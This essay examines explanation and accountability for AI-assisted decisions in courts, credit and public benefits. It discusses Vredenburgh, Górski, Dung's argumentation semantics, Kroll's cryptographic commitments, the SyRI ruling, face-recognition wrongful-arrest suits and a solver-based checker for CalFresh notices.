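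But passing that test is not enough. In the search of 1,000,000 photographs, a correct match passes it easily, but only about 5% of matches are correct. A court needs a match to be probably correct and to depend on the right thing. Testing can help with both. An expert could replace the face in a picture without changing the background and see whether the match disappears. If the match remains, the program is relying on something other than the face, and a low average error rate should not reassure anyone.

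The gatecrasher's problem can arise in official decisions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how the Dutch tax authorities looked for childcare-benefit fraud with a model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Nationality, like a seat at the rodeo, is not evidence of what a particular family did, but the authorities penalised families the model had flagged and told them to repay the money.

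### Reasons a person can use

Those families needed more than better odds. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to look after her own interests when an institution makes decisions about her. People need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and how the institution applied them so they can object to a mistake or an unfair rule. Even if a model were never wrong, a person could not plan without knowing which factors counted.

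A right to reasons has drawbacks. An applicant who learns that a lender counts credit cards may close one without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender has to switch to a less accurate model to provide reasons, it will wrongly refuse more applicants. But a comparison of accuracy should count the errors that remain after people complain. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 400. If reasons enable 150 of those 400 to have their refusals corrected, while nobody can contest the opaque model's decisions, the readable model ends up with 250 wrong refusals and is the more accurate choice.

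*"Just" accuracy?* makes a related reply to London. It grants that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. The distinction seems right, because a patient who takes lithium wants it to work, while a patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else can reasonably ask why.

An explanation may also reveal a rule that nobody should defend. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that people cannot follow from models whose rules people can follow but that make no intuitive sense. Suppose an employer's model marks applicants down for using the web browser that came with their computer. Everyone can understand the rule, and it might predict who will stay in the job, but that doesn't settle whether the employer should use it. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document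 why they chose the data, the target and the rule, so others can judge those choices. Validation alone would not provide that record, nor would a chart of the model's inputs.

### Justifiable AI and argument-based explanations

Górski's proposal for "justifiable AI" starts from the difference between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, but nobody expects her to report her mood or the firing of her neurons. Under Polish law, a court that hears an expert cannot just write that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski expects the same of a bank that buys a credit score. The bank would have to connect the applicant's circumstances with the relevant law and contract terms, in a form the applicant could dispute.

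This comes closer than a list of weights to what a refused applicant wants. But a bank could write a respectable justification for a refusal that the model had actually based on her postcode. Górski suggests that language models might draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but such a system could produce a justification for almost any decision. He presents a legal analysis and no experiment, so it is unclear whether justifications would help applicants contest decisions more successfully.

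A bank's stated reason for refusing an applicant should have to be consistent with its other decisions. Suppose the bank says it refused an applicant because her debts exceeded 40% of her income. If 300 of the last 1,000 people it approved also had debts above 40% of their income, the stated reason cannot be the whole rule. An auditor could check this without seeing inside the model. Judges face a rougher version of this test, because lawyers quote their reasons back to them in later cases.

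Prajescu and Confalonieri propose that AI systems explain legal decisions as structured arguments. They draw each argument as a point and each objection as an arrow to the argument it attacks. In one of their examples, a driver with a green light hits a pedestrian who crossed on red. The driver says the pedestrian ran out unpredictably and claims to have reacted as well as possible. The pedestrian's side answers that the pedestrian is a child who doesn't understand traffic rules, and that the driver was distracted, was speeding and had time to stop.

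Prajescu and Confalonieri give the case to the pedestrian because his side has a consistent set of five arguments and the driver's has only four. This misapplies the method, and it would let a lawyer win just by adding arguments. In Phan Minh Dung's original definition, a set of arguments is "preferred" if it answers every attack on it and no other argument can be added to it, however many arguments it contains.

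Under Dung's definition, the driver's four arguments fail because nothing rebuts the points about speeding and the pedestrian's age. But another set survives, in which the driver reacted as well as he could and the claims that he was at fault and that the pedestrian was at fault both fail. The diagram leaves the outcome open until the court decides whether the driver was distracted. This result is more useful than the paper's because it identifies the fact the parties should be arguing about.

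Prajescu and Confalonieri built their examples by hand and did not test the method on a trained model or in a court. A neural network does not reach its outputs by weighing arguments like these, so someone would have to show that the diagram matched what the network did. The method looks more promising for systems that reason with explicit rules, or as a way for people to organise a dispute about a model's output.

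### What courts, analysts and clients can accept

London's argument does not apply well to criminal trials. Doctors can see whether a patient improves, and their mistakes eventually appear in the data. A wrongful conviction produces no comparable sign, so a court depends on tests done elsewhere. Zerilli and colleagues have a stronger argument for admitting a program's results in court. Courts already rely on eyewitnesses, whose brains nobody can inspect, and it would be strange to hear a doubtful witness but exclude a match from a well-tested program. The comparison is fair only if the defence can examine the program as thoroughly as it can question the witness about the light and the distance. Even then, the gatecrasher example is a reason not to convict on group statistics alone, and Vredenburgh's argument applies to a prisoner at least as much as to a borrower.

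Accuracy is often enough for an analyst who is deciding where to look. If 10,000 satellite pictures arrive each day and her team can examine 200, she mainly needs to know that the tool puts the important ones near the top, because a person will then look at them. It's harder to defend an assessment by pointing to the tool's accuracy. London's condition of testing on the task at hand requires known answers that intelligence services may not have, and Hill's worry about unstable systems is more serious when an adversary is trying to fool them. The gatecrasher problem matters less to the analyst than to a judge, because she can report a 30% chance of an attack as 30%, and a government can prepare for it without accusing anyone. The problem returns if officials use the figure to detain a particular person.

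A client that makes many similar decisions has the best case for accepting accuracy alone. An insurer pricing 100,000 policies can tolerate mistakes about individuals if they largely cancel out, and it will eventually learn from its claims whether they do. A customer has only one policy, so a mistake about her isn't offset by others. She is in much the same position as Vredenburgh's citizen, particularly if she can't easily go elsewhere.

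The gatecrasher example is less useful to a refused borrower. A bank that turns her down because of a 60% risk of default is predicting what she will do, and has not found that she did anything wrong. If the bank freezes her account because a model flagged her for fraud, it is treating her as a suspect. It then needs evidence about what she did, and she needs reasons specific enough to answer.

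## Who answers for a decision that rests on a model?

A man jailed over a mistaken face match may get a good explanation of the match and still have nobody to hold responsible. The detective can blame the software, its developer can say that police misused it, and the department can say that the detective broke the rules. A better explanation of the network's calculation would not settle that dispute, because the dispute is about what people did.

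In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, in Bovens's view, the actor is only providing information.

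Publishing a model's code or error rates does not by itself make anyone accountable, because no particular body has to examine them and the publisher doesn't have to answer questions. Bovens makes the same point about open government.

An explanation of the model is most useful when the person who relied on it is questioned about the decision. If a heatmap shows that a face match depended on the background of the photograph, a judge can ask the detective why she didn't notice. But the detective also has to justify running the search, trusting the result and asking for a warrant, and no explanation method covers those choices. The model can't be held responsible in her place, because a court can't fine or imprison it. Even a complete explanation of the mistake doesn't release or compensate the person who was jailed because of it.

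### When the law asks for reasons

The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, the lawyer Mason Kortz and their colleagues found in *Accountability of AI under the Law* (2017) that the law makes people explain their decisions only some of the time, usually when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it; finding a mistake would be useful, for example because a court could reverse the decision; and there is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as poor information, an odd result or doubts about the decision-maker's honesty. The refusal of CK's phone contract met all three conditions, since it affected her, the operator could reverse it, and her good credit score made the refusal look odd.

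Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues want an explanation to identify the main factors in a decision, show whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or show why two similar cases ended differently. Requiring such explanations has drawbacks. Engineers have to build the system that produces them, companies worry about revealing their secrets, and a general requirement could push developers towards less accurate models. A person can usually try to explain a decision afterwards without preparation, but a computer system may be able to do so only if its developers planned for it and stored the right data. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues would therefore hold AI to roughly the same standard as people for the time being, and use statistical evidence or mathematical guarantees where those work better.

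Requiring a reason to suspect a mistake seems the weakest part of this as a guide for models. A man arrested for a robbery in a state he has never visited knows that something went wrong, but a job applicant whom software ranked 40th has nothing to compare her result with and may not know that software ranked her. US credit law avoids the problem by entitling every refused applicant to reasons, whether or not she suspects a mistake.

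### Proving that an agency followed its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) doubt that publishing source code is the right remedy. Someone who reads an agency's code can't tell whether the agency ran it on her case, and publishing the rule for choosing tax audits would help people evade audits. Kroll and colleagues instead want the agency to use a four-step procedure to prove that it fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

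1. Before deciding any cases, the agency calculates commitment = hash(rule, random key) and publishes the result. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and in practice the agency can't find a different rule that gives the same string. The commitment works like a sealed envelope.
2. For each person, the agency publishes a similar commitment to the data it used, and announces the outcome.
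3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data with which anyone can check that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives that outcome. The check reveals neither the rule nor the data.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the agency to hand over the rule and the key, and confirm that they produce the published string.

With such proofs, the Houston teachers could have checked that SAS had applied the same formula to all of them, without SAS revealing it. They still wouldn't have learned whether the formula measured good teaching. An agency can consistently apply a terrible rule, and a result based on wrong data will still have a valid proof. Similar proofs can establish particular facts about a secret rule, such as that it never uses nationality, but someone has to decide which facts matter. Proofs for a large neural network also take far more computing than producing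 the output, so the method suits a tax-audit rule better than a face search.

### SyRI

The Dutch government offered no proof of this kind for SyRI, a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI was separate from the childcare-benefit model. It let public bodies combine records on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and many other matters. A secret risk model then flagged people for possible investigation. Several civil-society organisations sued the State, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

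The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system pursued it. The State said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the court could not verify this because the State had not disclosed the model or its risk indicators. The State argued that people could adjust their behaviour if it did. The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court was concerned about discrimination too, because the authorities had used the system in poorer districts and no one could test whether the model was biased.

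So the State had to answer for a law with too few safeguards. No official had to justify a particular investigation, and the court did not find that SyRI had flagged any particular person wrongly. The remedy was still strong, since the legislation lost its binding force and the government did not appeal. The ruling protected people who never knew that SyRI had flagged them and so could never have sued over it.

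Under this judgment, a short points table would have failed in the same way if the State had kept it secret. The court did not say that a model nobody can fully explain is always unlawful, though the judgment is sometimes cited as if it were about complicated algorithms.

### Gatlin v. Welle and the problem of many hands

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a transit police detective, Matthew Shute, struggled to identify two men from grainy video after they beat a security guard on a train platform outside St Louis. Face-recognition software then suggested Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

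According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the photographs in the database were largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in operating the software. Gatlin sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in Missouri held that he had alleged enough to pursue a claim against the police department for failing to train the officers. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish any of them.

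The claim is about training because US civil-rights law does not make a city liable merely for employing an officer who violates somebody's rights. The plaintiff has to trace the violation to the city's own policy, custom or deliberate neglect. The department therefore has to answer for how it prepared its officers, not for the wrong match itself. The detective had apparently received a policy warning about relying on such matches. A warning is a poor substitute for training, but it could help the department shift the blame to him.

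ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) reports that Gatlin has since amended the complaint to add product-liability claims against Amazon Web Services, which develops and supplies the Rekognition software. Amazon replies that its terms of service prohibit police from using the software for criminal investigations. A court might reasonably ask what Amazon did to enforce that term.

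Outsiders often can't work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum, such as a court, can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers proportionate individual blame the fairest, but it requires the forum to know what each person did. Courts often avoid that difficulty by holding the organisation responsible.

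A lawyer who doesn't yet know who did what may start by suing everyone who might be responsible. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) concerns a man arrested over a crime in a city more than 300 miles from his home. The complaint named the city, two officers, the sheriff whose office runs face searches and a second sheriff, who keeps the database. The caption of the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names the second sheriff.

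Sometimes the individual officer has to answer for the decision. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, although he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective immunity. According to the complaint, department policy required officers to treat face recognition matches only as leads. A clear policy can therefore help protect a department from liability while leaving a detective who ignored it liable.

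The corroboration does not have to be strong. In a Detroit case, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff out of a photo line-up after a face search had led police to include her picture. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge ruled for the officer, who had not immediately known of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. The two rulings are compatible, but together they could give police a reason to seek a witness's agreement instead of checking an alibi, even though that agreement is weak evidence after a face search.

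### Blame and the nearest human

One common way of settling these disputes is to blame the human operator of the automated system that failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that this can protect the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Many accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots abruptly had to fly by hand, in conditions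 they had little practice in. They made serious errors, but the designers and the airline had helped to create the situation.

Elish's case histories show how blame can settle on an operator, but not how often it does or that the nearest human is always a scapegoat. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer named Jager took full responsibility, under oath, for arresting a man named Killinger on an uncorroborated face match. Jager had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since he could have looked for other evidence before making the arrest. But Killinger's lawyer says that such arrests were happening regularly and that the city had failed to train its officers. If so, punishing Jager alone would leave the next officer likely to do the same.

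Organisations often promise a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a model's output before anyone acts on it. Even if she can't explain the output, it is fair to ask her why she relied on it. She can say what she compared it with, what she knew about its error rate and why she thought that was enough. US intelligence staff are already in this position, since Directive 505 makes them accountable for analysis that uses AI. But it is unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake she had no way to detect.

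A reviewer's working conditions matter more here than her grasp of the model. If she has to clear 300 alerts in a seven-hour day, she has 84 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to open a file and check a fact. If she also needs a manager's approval to reject an alert but not to accept one, the manager has made most of her decisions in advance and should answer for them. Showing her an explanation would probably make little difference, since explanations did little to help people catch mistakes in experiments.

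The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, due to apply to uses such as these from December 2027, partly address this. Organisations must give reviewers the training, authority and support they need, and reviewers must be able to override the system. For remote biometric identification, which includes some face searches, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. A second reviewer is a sensible precaution against carelessness, but is less useful when a stranger really does look like the suspect, because both reviewers may make the same mistake.

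### Records that let a court trace a decision

Minnesota Lawyer (2023) describes the case of Kylese Perryman, whom police held for five days although he had forearm tattoos that the suspect lacked. His claim survived an early motion partly because it was unclear who had identified him and whether the software or a person had made the mistake. Police could have answered both questions on the day of the arrest from a few lines in a log.

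| Record | What it can show | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and cutoff | Whether this was the system that somebody had tested | Whoever installed or updated it |
| Inputs, with original and edited images | Wrong data or an altered photograph | The operator |
| Prompts | A slanted question | The user |
| Full output, including lower-ranked candidates | What the reviewer could have noticed | The reviewer |
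| Reviewer's name, time spent, overrides and reasons | Whether anyone made an independent judgment | The reviewer, or the manager who set the workload |
| Test reports, with dates and conditions | What people knew about errors when they approved the system | The developer and the buyer |
| Policies and training records | Whether staff knew the limits of the tool | The organisation |

Records of overrides are especially informative in bulk. Suppose tests show a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer has accepted 4,998 of its last 5,000 outputs. About 250 of those 5,000 were probably wrong, so she must have accepted nearly all of the wrong ones. The record of time spent would help show whether she was careless or had no chance to check.

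A decision-maker can question a face recognition match only if the documents they receive mention it. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that Randal Reid's case ended in a $200,000 settlement. He and others were accused of theft and bank fraud, and none of the affidavits supporting the warrants mentioned face recognition. The same judge signed all the warrants based on "a credible source". If the affidavits had named the software, the judge could at least have asked what other evidence the police had.

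Records also have to last long enough. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, but Gatlin was in jail for longer than that. A better minimum would be the period in which a person can bring a claim. Keeping searches for years also means keeping photographs of innocent people, so access would need strict limits.

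The organisation with the most to lose usually keeps the records, as Fujitsu did with Horizon's fault log. The commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would help with this too. A police force could publish a hash of each day's search log, which would keep the log private but let a court tell if the force had later altered it. The hash would not stop an officer from leaving a search out of the log.

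### Software that checks official explanations

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose checking the explanations that agencies send to the public, without examining the model. They tried this on notices from CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefits, it has to send a notice giving the legal basis, and most people will see no other account of the decision.

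A language model, OpenAI's o1, first translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. One of them amounts to this:

if gross income > limit for household size, then not eligible

The language model then translates the reasoning in the notice into the same form. A separate program called a solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the stated reasons and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules, so an official or a lawyer knows where to look. A conflict means the notice fails to justify the decision, which might still be correct on other grounds.

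In the paper's worked example, a county stopped a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was too high for a household of one. The solver found the county's notice consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a conflict and named the income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases from public records of appeal hearings, and report an overall accuracy of 97.7%. But they made every faulty example by reversing the outcome, which produces notices a county is unlikely to write, like one approving someone because his income is too high. Real notices go wrong in less obvious ways, such as using an old income limit or counting a lodger as part of the household, and the experiment didn't test any of these. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it claims that the method finds violations in notices that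 look reasonable to human readers.

The software was also less good at identifying the relevant rule than at noticing a conflict. Its score for this, called F1, combines recall r (the share of the expected rules that it named) with precision p (the share of the rules it named that were expected):

F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

For income cases, F1 was 0.51. According to the paper, the software consistently named the expected rule, which would make recall about 1 and precision about 0.34. So roughly two-thirds of the rules it named were not the one at issue. A lawyer could sort through them, but an applicant without a lawyer might rely on the wrong rule.

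Errors in the translation could be harder to spot. The worked example uses an income limit of $2,082, but the hearing record gives two limits, $1,354 under the ordinary test and $2,082 for a more generous category. The man's income exceeded both, so the choice of limit made no difference to him. For someone with an income of $1,700, it could decide whether the notice was valid. The same language model also translates both the law and the notice, so it might make the same error in both, and the solver would then find them consistent.

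Even with perfect translations, the software would miss some mistakes. It looks up the rules that a notice relies on, so it might pass a notice that ignores an exemption, such as the one that spares households with an elderly or disabled member from the ordinary income test. It also can't determine whether the stated reason was the real one, so it would pass a notice that gave a lawful pretext.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge several of these limits and call the system a proof of concept. An agency could run it on every notice before posting it, which is a great practical advantage because most people never appeal. It would work equally well whether a neural network, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker had made the decision. The obvious next experiment is to run it on notices that hearing judges have rejected. These could be found through the public registry that supplied the 50 cases,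 which records how each appeal ended.
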